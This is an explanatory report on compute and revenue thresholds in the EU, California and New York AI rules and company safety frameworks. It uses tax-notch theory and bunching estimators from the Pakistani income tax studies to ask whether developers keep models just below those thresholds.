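# Cliffs and graduated obligations in AI regulation: do risk thresholds push developers to stay just below them?

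## What AI risk thresholds are and what crossing one triggers

A risk threshold in AI regulation is a level of some measured quantity above which a rule imposes further duties on the developer of an AI model. The quantity is usually the computation used to train the model, but sometimes it is the developer's revenue or the model's capabilities. The European Union, California and New York have written such thresholds into law, and the larger AI companies have set their own in internal safety policies.

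Regulators use thresholds because they cannot examine every model to find out which ones could do serious harm. Duties such as adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) make sense for those few models but would be wasted on thousands of small ones. A threshold based on a number the developer already has can separate the two groups roughly and with little effort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric itself if it stops tracking what they care about.

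Crossing a threshold usually leads to designation, the legal or internal decision that a model or developer falls in the more heavily regulated class. However, the European Commission may also designate a model that used less computation than the EU's threshold, and a developer whose model used more may argue that the model does not belong in the class.

### Notches, kinks and bunching

Economists who study taxes classify thresholds by how the total burden changes at the line. A threshold where the total burden jumps is called a notch, or cliff. For example, if a car park charges 3 euros for a stay of up to two hours and 8 euros for anything longer, a driver who comes back a minute late pays 5 euros more.

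An income tax bracket instead creates a kink, a point where the burden starts to rise faster but doesn't jump. Suppose the tax is 20% on income up to 50,000 euros and 40% on income above that. Someone whose pay rises from 50,000 to 50,001 euros owes 40 cents on the last euro, and the tax on the first 50,000 doesn't change. People who fear that a raise into a higher bracket will leave them poorer are mistaking a kink for a notch. Let B(x) be the total burden on someone at size x, and let x* be the threshold. At a notch, even the smallest step past x* raises B by a fixed amount ΔB. At a kink, only the slope of B increases.

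Drivers who know the car park's prices will hurry back, so many cars would probably leave in the last few minutes before the two hours are up and relatively few just after. This pattern is called bunching, an excess of people, firms or products just on the side of a threshold where charges or obligations are lighter.

The car park could also charge differently. It could add 50 cents for each further quarter of an hour, which makes a step schedule, or a row of small notches. Or it could charge by the minute between the second hour and the fifth, which makes a ramp. Graduated obligations are legal duties that follow either pattern, growing with size or risk in several small steps or continuously. Most existing AI rules look more like the car park's original pricing. A developer whose training run goes slightly over the EU's upper threshold takes on all the duties attached to it.

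### What the rules measure, and when anyone knows the answer

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The developer measures it and can estimate it well before training begins. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The EU's upper threshold is 10^25 FLOP. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would use about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP if trained on 16 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and about 1.02 × 10^25 if trained on 17 trillion, just over it. The developer therefore knows in advance which side of the threshold such a run will fall on, and can easily change that by adjusting the amount of training text.

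*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that California's count of training compute includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the main training run, so a developer can push a model over the threshold by improving it later. Regulators depend largely on the developer's own records for this count.

A revenue threshold applies to the whole company, not to a single model, and uses a figure that companies already calculate for reasons unrelated to AI. California uses gross revenue over the preceding calendar year, so a developer knows soon after New Year whether it is over the threshold, and nothing it does to a training run will change the figure. A threshold can also be based on spending. The New York legislature first passed a bill that covered developers spending more than $100 million a year on compute, according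 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and the governor's amendments replaced that test with a revenue threshold.

Tested capability is the quantity closest to what regulators worry about, and the hardest to measure. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do in tests, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. The developer normally runs the tests, sometimes with outside evaluators, and can only do so once the model has been trained. Unlike a revenue figure, the result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers haven't found the instructions and tools that bring the ability out.

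Compute and capability are linked in law. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as published by ai-act-law.eu, a model belongs in the more heavily regulated class if it has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. The figure is a proxy for a slower and more contestable judgement, and it can miss risky models. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's models of autumn 2025 fell below California's compute threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

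### The European Union's two lines

The AI Act attaches duties to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this class, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission raised the threshold from the 10^22 FLOP proposed in an earlier working paper, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

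The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this lower threshold indicative. A model above 10^23 FLOP may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and one below it may be general enough. A developer whose model counts must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only the modification.

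The Act presumes that a model reaching the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the Union's market or its public at large. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. It must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack.

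Open-source developers face a bigger jump than others. Below 10^25 FLOP, developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. They lose these exemptions when the model is classified as posing systemic risk, so they take on the duties they had been spared at the same time as the new ones.

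The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of turnover, and a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Studies of whether developers reacted to the 10^25 line should account for these dates, because developers made most of their decisions up to mid-2026 without any immediate prospect of a fine.

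### Whether the 10^25 figure still stands

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the systemic-risk presumption and the duties of model developers. The list of changes in the amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), skips from Article 50 to Article 56. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, likewise finds no suspension or deferral of the duties on general-purpose models. The delay that many summaries described applies to other parts of the law. The rules for high-risk AI systems (uses of AI in sensitive areas and in regulated products) now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

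The threshold can also change without such an amendment. Under Article 51, the Commission must adjust it by delegated act (a decision it can take under powers the law already gives it) when technical progress makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April, even though tens of models were about to pass the threshold. There is no sign of a delegated act since then, so the threshold appears still to be 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. A developer planning a training run for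 2027 has less reason than a taxpayer to assume that the threshold will be the same when the run ends.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets one threshold for models and another for companies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. A large frontier developer is a company that develops such models and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same two thresholds after her amendments but starts to apply later than California's law.

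Every developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report on it, covering such things as its intended uses. Most of the obligations fall on developers over both thresholds, who must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In California they must also send the state assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and set up anonymous channels for whistleblowers. In New York they must file a disclosure statement that names their owners, keep it current, and pay fees towards the cost of the programme. Both states also require reports of critical safety incidents, within fifteen days in California and 72 hours in New York, and sooner where lives are in danger.

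| Line | Lighter side | What crossing adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | No general-purpose model duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, training summary |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | The duties above, with exemptions for open-source models | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity; open-source exemptions end |
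| California and New York, 10^26 FLOP | No frontier-model duties | Public report on each new frontier model |
| California and New York, $500 million in revenue, for developers already above 10^26 FLOP | Public report on each new frontier model | Published risk framework and risk assessments; whistleblower channels (California); ownership disclosure and fees (New York) |

The duties that come with crossing the same compute threshold therefore depend on a company's revenue. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP takes on fairly light duties, and the heavier ones apply only once its revenue grows enough. A company that already takes in billions must meet all of them at once. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law, but its developer has no duties for it under either state's frontier law.

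The penalties also differ widely. California's fine is at most $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $15 million. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed had fines ten times as high and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban and cut the fines, which made the cliff much lower.

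### Lines that companies draw for themselves

In a company safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which capabilities it would regard as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. If tests indicate that a model could, for example, give substantial help to someone trying to make biological weapons, the company places it in a higher class and applies stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's parameters, closer monitoring of users, or a later release. A company may also do this when it hasn't established that the model crossed the threshold but can't rule it out, which is called precautionary designation.

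Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and SB 53 has given them some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework that covers testing, safeguards, incident response and security, including for models that only their own employees use. Each company chooses its own standards and methods, but once it publishes them it must follow them, and it has thirty days to publish any change with a justification. It can be fined for false or misleading statements. In the EU, a public authority sets the threshold and the developer reports where its model falls, whereas under a safety framework the developer sets the threshold, designs and runs the test, interprets the result and faces the consequences of a positive finding.

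A developer that wants to avoid that cost, or the cost of a legal designation, might train a smaller model, test it less thoroughly, or describe the results more cautiously than the evidence warrants. It might do none of these if complying costs little compared with the value of a better model. Does a large jump in duties change what developers build, measure and say?

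## Why a jump in obligations makes it pay to stop short

A jump in duties matters little to a developer whose next model would fall far below or far above the threshold, but a developer that would otherwise end up slightly over has a reason to change its plans. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions observers who worry that companies will keep their models just under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP for this reason. Economists developed a model of such behaviour for income tax, which can be used to work out how far above a threshold developers would still have reason to stop short.

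The US Saver's Credit, a tax break for retirement saving, is a simple example. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) describes a married couple who could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits if their income was $30,000, but only 20% if it was $30,001. The extra dollar could cost them $600. A couple who knew the rule would turn down that dollar, and probably the next few hundred, but not a job that paid $10,000 more. Much of the theory of notches is about finding the income in between at which either choice would suit them equally.

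### Who stops at the threshold

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, set out the model that Slemrod also uses. Each person chooses how much to earn by weighing after-tax income against effort. Because people differ in ability, they choose different incomes. If everyone pays the same rate of tax, incomes spread smoothly, without pile-ups or gaps. This is the counterfactual distribution, the one that would exist without the threshold.

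Now suppose the government adds a notch at an income z*. People who would have earned z* or less carry on as before. Someone who would have earned slightly more can avoid the whole jump in tax by giving up a little income, and also works less, so they stop at z*. For people further up, the saving is about the same but the income they would have to give up is larger. At some point the two balance, and the person there, called the marginal buncher, is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and crossing it. Everyone who would have earned more than that person crosses the threshold and pays the extra tax.

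The notch therefore leaves a pile of people at z* and an empty stretch just above it. Economists call the shortage in that stretch missing mass. If people react as the model assumes, the missing mass is about as large as the pile, because the people missing from the stretch have moved to z*. Their number is roughly the distance from z* to the marginal buncher's original income, multiplied by the number of people per euro of income in that range. The same notch therefore moves more people where more of them have incomes close to z*.

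### The dominated region

Some of the incomes just above a notch make no sense for anybody. A person there could earn less, work less and still take home more money by moving down to z*. This range is the dominated region, and Kleven and Waseem give its width as

(ΔT + Δt·z*) / (1 − t − Δt)

Here t is the tax rate below the threshold, ΔT is a fixed charge for crossing it, and Δt is the increase in the rate, which applies to a person's whole income once they cross. The numerator is the total jump in tax at z*, and the denominator is the share of each further euro that a person keeps after crossing. Their ratio is the extra income a person needs to get back to the take-home pay they had at the threshold.

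Suppose a tax takes 20% of incomes up to 50,000 euros, and 22% of the whole income of anyone who earns more. There is no fixed charge, so ΔT is zero and the jump is 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 euros. Above 50,000 euros, a person keeps 78 cents of each further euro, so the dominated region is 1,000 / 0.78, or about 1,282 euros wide. Someone who earns 50,000 euros takes home 40,000, the same as someone who earns 51,282, and everyone in between takes home less.

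This calculation doesn't depend on how people feel about work, so the dominated region is the minimum range of incomes that a notch affects. The marginal buncher's original income is higher than the top of that region, because most people would accept somewhat lower take-home pay in return for less effort. How much higher depends on the elasticity of earnings, the percentage by which people raise their earnings when the share they keep of an additional euro rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.2, within the range that Kleven and Waseem estimated for self-employed Pakistanis, their equation gives the marginal buncher an original income of about 56,000 euros. People who would have earned between 50,000 and 56,000 euros stop at 50,000, and nobody earns between 50,000 and about 55,700. This gap ends slightly below 56,000 because people who cross the threshold keep less of each euro and so work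 a little less.

### Why a kink moves fewer people

Suppose the government charges the 22% only on the part of income above 50,000 euros. The notch becomes a kink, and the incentive to stop there nearly disappears. By earning 100 euros less, a person on 50,100 euros would take home 922 euros more under the notch but 78 euros less under the kink. Under the kink, only the saving in effort could make earning less worthwhile.

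Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, worked out how far above a kink people still stop at it. As a fraction of z*, the distance is

e·Δt / (1 − t)

where e is the elasticity and Δt is now the rise in the rate on income above the threshold only. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.02 / 0.8, or 0.5%. The kink stops people who would have earned up to 50,250 euros, while the notch stopped people who would have earned up to 56,000.

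That comparison is a little unfair because the notch raises much more tax. A steeper kink, where the rate goes from 20% to 40%, costs someone earning 56,000 euros about as much as the notch does (1,200 euros against 1,120). Yet it leads only people who would have earned up to about 53,000 euros to stop at the threshold. People just above a kink owe little additional tax, so they gain little by earning less, whereas people just above a notch owe the whole jump.

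Kinks and notches also differ when people hardly adjust their work. If the elasticity is zero, nobody bunches at a kink, but everyone who would have been in the dominated region above a notch still moves down, because staying there leaves them with less money for no benefit. A pile-up at a notch therefore doesn't prove that people are very flexible about how much they earn.

### A worked example for an AI developer

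The amounts in this example are invented to illustrate the model. T now means the threshold itself, in FLOP, and x* now means the training compute the developer would use if there were no threshold.

The developer can train at some other size x, but it then loses L·(ln(x*/x))², where L is an amount of money and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero at x* and grows slowly at first, then faster. Because the loss depends only on the ratio of x to x*, a 10% shortfall costs the same whether the model is large or small. If L is $200 million, a developer that trains at half its best size loses about $96 million.

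Crossing T costs a fixed amount F, however far beyond T the model goes. A developer whose best size is above T has two sensible choices. It can train at x* and pay F, or it can train at exactly T and lose L·(ln(x*/T))². Going lower than T would add to the loss without saving anything, and stopping between T and x* would mean paying F for a worse model. The developer therefore stops at T if the loss there is smaller than F, which is the case when

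x* < T·exp(√(F/L))

If F is 8 million dollars, F/L is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2. Since exp(0.2) is about 1.22, developers that want up to about 22% more compute than T stop at T. If F is 2 million dollars, the square root is 0.1 and the limit falls to about 10.5%.

| Best size | Loss from stopping at T | If F is $8 million | If F is $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% above T | $0.5 million | Stops | Stops |
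| 10% above T | $1.8 million | Stops | Stops |
| 20% above T | $6.6 million | Stops | Crosses |
| 30% above T | $13.8 million | Crosses | Crosses |

The choice is easy for developers very close to the threshold. The model mentioned earlier, with 17 trillion tokens of training text, would be about 2% over the EU's threshold. If L is $200 million, cutting enough text to get under the threshold would cost the developer about $78,000 and save it $8 million.

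The marginal buncher, at the other end, is a developer that wants to use 22% more compute than the threshold. It gains nothing by stopping short, because the 8 million dollars it saves in duties equals the value it loses by building a smaller model. The regulator, however, loses oversight of a model only slightly weaker than those it was supposed to cover.

If 40 planned models had best sizes spread evenly on a log scale between T and ten times T, three or four would stop at the threshold with F at 8 million, and one or two with F at 2 million.

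### The square root, and what it means for small jumps

Cutting F from $8 million to $2 million reduces the jump to a quarter but only halves the range of developers that stop short, from 0.2 to 0.1 in logarithms. Halving the range again, to about 5%, would require cutting F to $500,000. If F instead rose fourfold, from $8 million to $32 million, the range would double to 0.4, and developers wanting up to 49% more compute than the threshold would stop short.

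The square root arises because a developer's loss rises with the square of the distance from its best model size. A developer loses almost nothing by making its model slightly smaller than that, so even a small F is enough to make it do so. As the distance grows, the loss rises faster, so each further increase in F adds fewer developers than the one before. Kleven and Waseem derive a similar relation in a simplified version of their tax model, where the square of the response is proportional to the jump. At a kink, the response itself is proportional to the change in the rate, so small kinks have very small effects.

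The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of evaluations, documentation and quality management under the strictest version of the rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. It put the cost at 0.42% of the roughly 234 million euros needed to build a model at 10^25 FLOP, or just under a million euros. That is negligible as a share of the investment, as the organisation said, but with L still at 200 million dollars, a jump of 1 million is enough to make developers stop just below T if they would otherwise use up to 7% more compute than that. The estimate also leaves out any losses from a delayed release, so the jump a developer faces under the final Act could be larger.

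Estimates for lighter rules vary more. The US Department of Commerce once proposed quarterly reports from companies whose models or computing clusters exceeded certain technical thresholds. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the official estimate of the paperwork among 15 companies, getting 333 hours a year each. At about 100 dollars an hour, that is some 33,000 dollars. Industry groups said the official figure was far too low, and one company head put the cost at up to 815,500 dollars a year. In the example, the lower cost would lead developers within 1.3% of the threshold to stop short, and the higher cost would do the same for those within 6.6%. The costs differ by a factor of more than 20 but the ranges by a factor of only about five, so a regulator can estimate the range fairly well even if its estimate of F is badly wrong.

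The range depends just as much on L, which is harder to estimate because it requires knowing what a slightly larger AI model would have earned. If L were 20 billion dollars, as it might be for a company competing to have the world's best model, an F of 8 million dollars would stop only developers wanting up to 2% more compute than the threshold. If L were 20 million dollars, the same F would stop those wanting up to 88% more. Under this model, the companies most likely to stop short are therefore those for which size matters least, such as a developer of a specialised product, rather than those at the frontier.

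### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that a developer knows the rule, knows its own costs and can choose any size. Frictions are obstacles to adjusting this way, such as ignorance of the threshold or the cost of changing plans. They explain why many Pakistani taxpayers remained in the dominated region. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) suggests one mechanism. People usually choose among a few scattered opportunities, not from a continuous range of incomes, so someone might take a job that pays slightly more than the threshold because the next best one pays far less. In the paper's model, a few people still have incomes just above a notch, and the cluster below it is spread out.

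A developer that has already reserved a cluster of chips for three months, or promised customers a model of a certain size, is in a similar position. If a developer can adjust but isn't sure how much compute later fine-tuning will need, it would probably aim somewhat below T to leave a margin for error.

Mistakes can also add to bunching. In US tax returns from 1979 to 1994, Saez found clear evidence of bunching only at the first kink, where people start to owe tax. Anagol and colleagues found that South African individuals and small firms treat the equivalent kink as if it were a notch, perhaps because of the hassle of making a payment or because they think the higher rate applies to all their income. People respond to the jump they believe they face. A developer whose lawyers expect the worst from a new regulator may therefore act on a much larger F than it would actually face.

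In the example, training a smaller model is the only way to stay below the threshold. Real thresholds can be avoided in other ways. Jerusalem charged a higher rate of property tax on the whole of an apartment once it exceeded 120 square metres, which raised the bill by about 1,682 shekels a year. Slemrod recounts an anecdote that some people bought two smaller adjacent apartments and knocked down the wall between them. An AI company might likewise reorganise its business to stay under a revenue threshold, which would reduce its duties without making its models less capable.

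A company can also leave the market. Kleven and Waseem point out that a large enough notch could make some people stop working, and that these would be people who would otherwise earn well above the threshold, since anyone close to it can reduce their earnings to just below it instead. Similarly, an AI developer could withhold a large model from the EU. Counting models just below 10^25 FLOP wouldn't reveal that response.

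Reputation could make developers less likely to stop just below the threshold, or even lead them to train past it. A developer that visibly trains to 99% of the threshold may look as though it has something to hide, and the damage to its reputation would be a reason not to stop there. Designation could also have benefits, if customers or governments took it as a sign that a model was both powerful and properly tested. If these benefits were worth 10 million dollars and the duties cost 8 million, reaching the threshold would bring a net gain of 2 million. Developers with a best size up to about 10% below T would then train larger models to reach it.

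Finally, the example concerns one model at one moment, while AI developers keep building larger ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer's best size would grow from T to 22% above it in about six and a half weeks. Stopping short would therefore pay only briefly for companies at the frontier, though a company whose models grow slowly could stay near the threshold for years.

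Growth also reduces the saving from stopping short if most of F is the one-time cost of setting up procedures, because a developer that will cross the threshold next year anyway only postpones that cost. Postponing 8 million dollars for a year is worth about 0.8 million to a company that pays 10% for its capital, which would make stopping short worthwhile only for developers within 6.5% of the threshold. A developer that expects the Commission to raise the EU's threshold in the meantime has more reason to wait, because it might then avoid the duties on that model altogether.

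## How bunching is measured, and what happened when a notch was removed

The theory predicts a pile of cases just below a notch and a shortage just above it. Measuring either requires knowing how many cases would have been there without the notch, which nobody can observe. The bunching estimator therefore estimates this counterfactual distribution from cases further away, which the notch should hardly have affected. Kleven and Waseem adapted the method to notches for their study of Pakistani income tax, which also covers a reform that replaced notches with kinks.

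### How the estimator works

Researchers sort people into narrow income bins and count the people in each. They then set aside a window of bins around the threshold, wide enough to hold both the pile and the gap, and fit a smooth curve to the counts in all the other bins. Inside the window, the curve estimates how many people each bin would have held without the notch. The excess is the total by which the observed counts exceed the curve in the window's bins below the threshold, and the missing mass is the total by which they fall short of it in the bins above.

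The lower edge of the window is easy to see if the pile is sharp, but the upper edge is harder to place because the gap fades out gradually. Waseem (2013), in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*, starts the upper edge close to the threshold and moves it up in small steps, fitting a new curve each time, until the missing mass in the gap equals the excess mass in the pile. This method assumes that the people in the pile came from the gap.

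The following example uses invented counts and the notch from the earlier tax example, where the rate on a person's whole income rises from 20% to 22% at 50,000 euros.

| Income in euros | People according to the curve | People observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 to 49,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 0 |
| 49,000 to 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 | +1,200 |
| 50,000 to 51,000 | 980 | 490 | −490 |
| 51,000 to 52,000 | 960 | 580 | −380 |
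| 52,000 to 53,000 | 940 | 700 | −240 |
| 53,000 to 54,000 | 920 | 830 | −90 |
| 54,000 to 55,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The excess is 1,200 people, 1.2 times the number who would normally be in that bin, and the missing mass is also 1,200. The bin just above the threshold lies entirely within the dominated region, where everyone would be better off at 50,000 euros. Yet half of the 980 people stayed there, so frictions must have kept them from moving.

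Kleven and Waseem use this share to estimate what would happen without frictions. If frictions also stopped half of the people further up who wanted to move, the pile would have been twice as large without them, at 2,400. On the curve, 2,400 people earn between 50,000 and about 52,500 euros, which implies a response of 2,500 euros, or 5% of income. This estimate is probably too low, because people further from the threshold gain less by moving, so even small frictions will stop them. For an upper estimate, Kleven and Waseem use the point where the gap closes, which is 54,000 euros here and implies a response of 8%. In their tax model, responses of 5% and 8% correspond to elasticities of about 0.03 and 0.09.

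### What Pakistani taxpayers did

Pakistan's income tax had unusually many notches because each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income. Self-employed people faced thirteen notches, with rates rising from 0 to 25%, and wage earners faced twenty. At 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income cost a self-employed person 12,500 rupees in tax and a wage earner 5,000. Kleven and Waseem's 2012 draft used all personal tax returns for three years, about a million a year.

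The thresholds were round numbers, and almost 60% of the self-employed reported incomes in whole thousands, so there would have been some bunching at 500,000 rupees even without a tax reason. Kleven and Waseem therefore separately analysed the people who didn't round. For the full group, they subtracted the bunching at similar round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000.

They found sharp bunching below every notch and missing mass above it. The excess at the notches they measured was 1.6 to 4.4 times the height of the counterfactual distribution among self-employed people who didn't round, but only 0.5 to 0.8 times among wage earners. However, many people didn't react. Between 50% and 80% of the self-employed who would have been in a dominated region stayed there, as did about 90% of wage earners.

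These results changed little in the later version of the study, a chapter of Waseem's thesis that has the same title as Kleven and Waseem's (2013) journal article, *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*. With a fourth year of data for the self-employed, the excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the counterfactual, and 51% to 86% of people in dominated regions stayed there. For wage earners, the excess was 0.3 to 0.8 times the counterfactual, and the share who stayed was still as high as 90%.

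Many of those who stayed seem to have misunderstood the tax. Self-employed people who had been in a dominated region in 2006 were 13 percentage points more likely than others to be just above a notch in 2007, when only about 1% of the whole group were. New filers made this mistake more often, and firms made it less often than individuals. Waseem found that 15% to 30% of people in dominated regions had entered a tax bill that didn't match their stated income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below a notch. People also learned over time, and among self-employed non-rounders who filed every year, the share just below notches rose from 25% in 2006 to 32% in 2009. An AI company with a legal department would probably make such mistakes less often than a self-employed taxpayer in Pakistan.

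The income people report on their tax returns may differ from what they earn. Employers separately reported what they paid their staff, and about two-thirds of the wage earners' bunching also appeared in those reports. Kleven and Waseem interpret this part as a real change in earnings. The rest could come from deductions or other income, which are harder for the tax office to check.

Another of Pakistan's thresholds resembles a designation. People with both wages and self-employment income counted as self-employed if at least half came from self-employment, and they then paid higher tax rates on all their income. The difference in tax averaged about 6% of income for people with mixed incomes. Waseem found an excess of people just below one half and a shortage above it that extended to a share of 87%. Some people had moved much further below one half than they needed to. Others reported exactly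 one half, where the higher rates applied, perhaps because they had misread the rule.

### Why small elasticities produced large responses

At 300,000 rupees, the tax rate for the self-employed rose from 5% to 7.5% of their whole income, which increased the tax due by 7,500 rupees. Waseem's lower estimate is that, without frictions, people who would otherwise have earned up to 27,500 rupees above the threshold would stop at it. That is a response of 9% of their income, but it implies an elasticity of only about 0.11.

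A person who gives up 27,500 rupees of income to avoid a 7,500-rupee jump in tax saves 27% of that income, in addition to the ordinary tax on it. The notch works like a very high tax rate on a short stretch of income. With the same elasticity, a kink that raised the marginal tax rate by 2.5 points would have led only people within about 850 rupees of the threshold to reduce their income to it. At most notches, the lower estimates of the elasticity were between 0.05 and 0.15 and the upper estimates between 0.10 and 0.25.

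### How far the estimates depend on the curve

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) first circulated *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* as "The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity". They object that the number of people who bunch depends both on how far they moved and on how many there were to move. Suppose 300 people bunch at a kink. If, without the kink, there would be 100 people in every 100 euros of income above it, the 300 came from a range of 300 euros. If there would be only 10, they came from a range of 3,000 euros, and the elasticity would be about ten times as large. The data can't show which is true because those people have already moved to the kink. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that bunching at a kink or a notch doesn't reveal the size of the elasticity unless the researcher assumes limits on how preferences vary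 between people.

The width of the gap above a notch is a second piece of evidence. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2017), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, prove that the empty interval above a notch can identify the elasticity, which a kink alone can't. The interval is wider when people are more flexible. This answers the objection in theory, but the Pakistani gaps weren't empty. A person slightly beyond the dominated region may have stayed there because moving wasn't worthwhile or because of frictions. Kleven and Waseem separate the two explanations by assuming that frictions are as common there as in the dominated region. Waseem acknowledges that this assumption is considerably stronger than the method's others.

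The choice of assumptions can change the estimate a good deal. Bertanha and colleagues reanalyzed Saez's data on a US tax credit for low earners. For married self-employed people, Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.77. A method that accounts for personal characteristics gave 0.55, and one that assumes only a limit on how steeply the underlying distribution can rise or fall gave a minimum of 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, the methods agreed.

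The Pakistani estimates also changed between versions. At the 500,000-rupee notch, the 2012 draft put the elasticity for self-employed non-rounders between 0.017 and 0.282, while Waseem's later figures were 0.062 and 0.079. The later version used another year of data, a simpler curve and a new rule for the window. Both versions clearly show bunching below the notch, but neither set of elasticities should be taken as precise.

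In *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, Goff accepts that bunching at a threshold is compelling evidence of some response if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. To measure the response, Goff calculates a range from a weaker assumption about the distribution's shape, and checks that assumption against data from before a reform or from a group the threshold doesn't affect. The assumption usually held in 27 published studies. The exceptions mostly involved choices not measured in money, which is a reason for caution in applying it to training compute, even if there were enough AI models to estimate a distribution.

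Frictions can distort the curve. Anagol and colleagues simulated taxpayers who choose among scattered opportunities, so some bunchers end up outside the window. The standard method counts them as taxpayers who didn't bunch, which pulls the curve up and makes the excess look too small. In some simulations the method understated the elasticity by as much as half, and its 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more than 90% of the time.

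Their alternative estimates the frictions from how widely the pile spreads. For small South African businesses, it gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks, about twice the standard method's estimates. The standard formula still works if the researcher knows the true counterfactual. The problem is also likely to be smaller in Pakistan, where the piles were sharp, though Waseem notes that people who cut their income well below a notch would not be counted. In both cases the error makes the response look too small, so it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that notches cause bunching.

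### The 2008 reform

A change in the rules provides better evidence because researchers can compare the distribution before and after. Blomquist and colleagues show that variation in the tax schedule can identify the elasticity if people's preferences stay the same. Pakistan made such a change for wage earners in tax year 2008. It kept the schedule with notches but let taxpayers use an alternative calculation at each threshold if that lowered their bill. Under the alternative, they paid the old rate on income up to the threshold and between 20% and 60% on income above it.

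Suppose the rate on the whole income rises from 4.5% to 6% at 650,000 rupees, and the alternative keeps the 4.5% rate up to that point and charges 30% on income above it. Someone who earns one rupee over the threshold would owe about 9,750 rupees more under the notch but less than one rupee more under the alternative. The alternative remains cheaper up to about 690,600 rupees, where the two bills are equal. Above that the ordinary schedule is cheaper, so people with higher incomes pay the same tax as before. The reform thus replaced the jump at each notch with a steep but gradual increase, spread in this example over about 40,600 rupees of income.

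The government raised the thresholds at the same time, for example from 600,000 to 650,000 rupees, so Kleven and Waseem could look for bunching both at the old notches, where the tax rate no longer changed, and at the new kinks. Bunching disappeared almost completely at the old notches. They found a little at the new kinks, but it wasn't statistically significant. They also found no gaps at the upper ends of the ramps, where the marginal rate fell again. The self-employed, whose notches the reform didn't change, continued to bunch.

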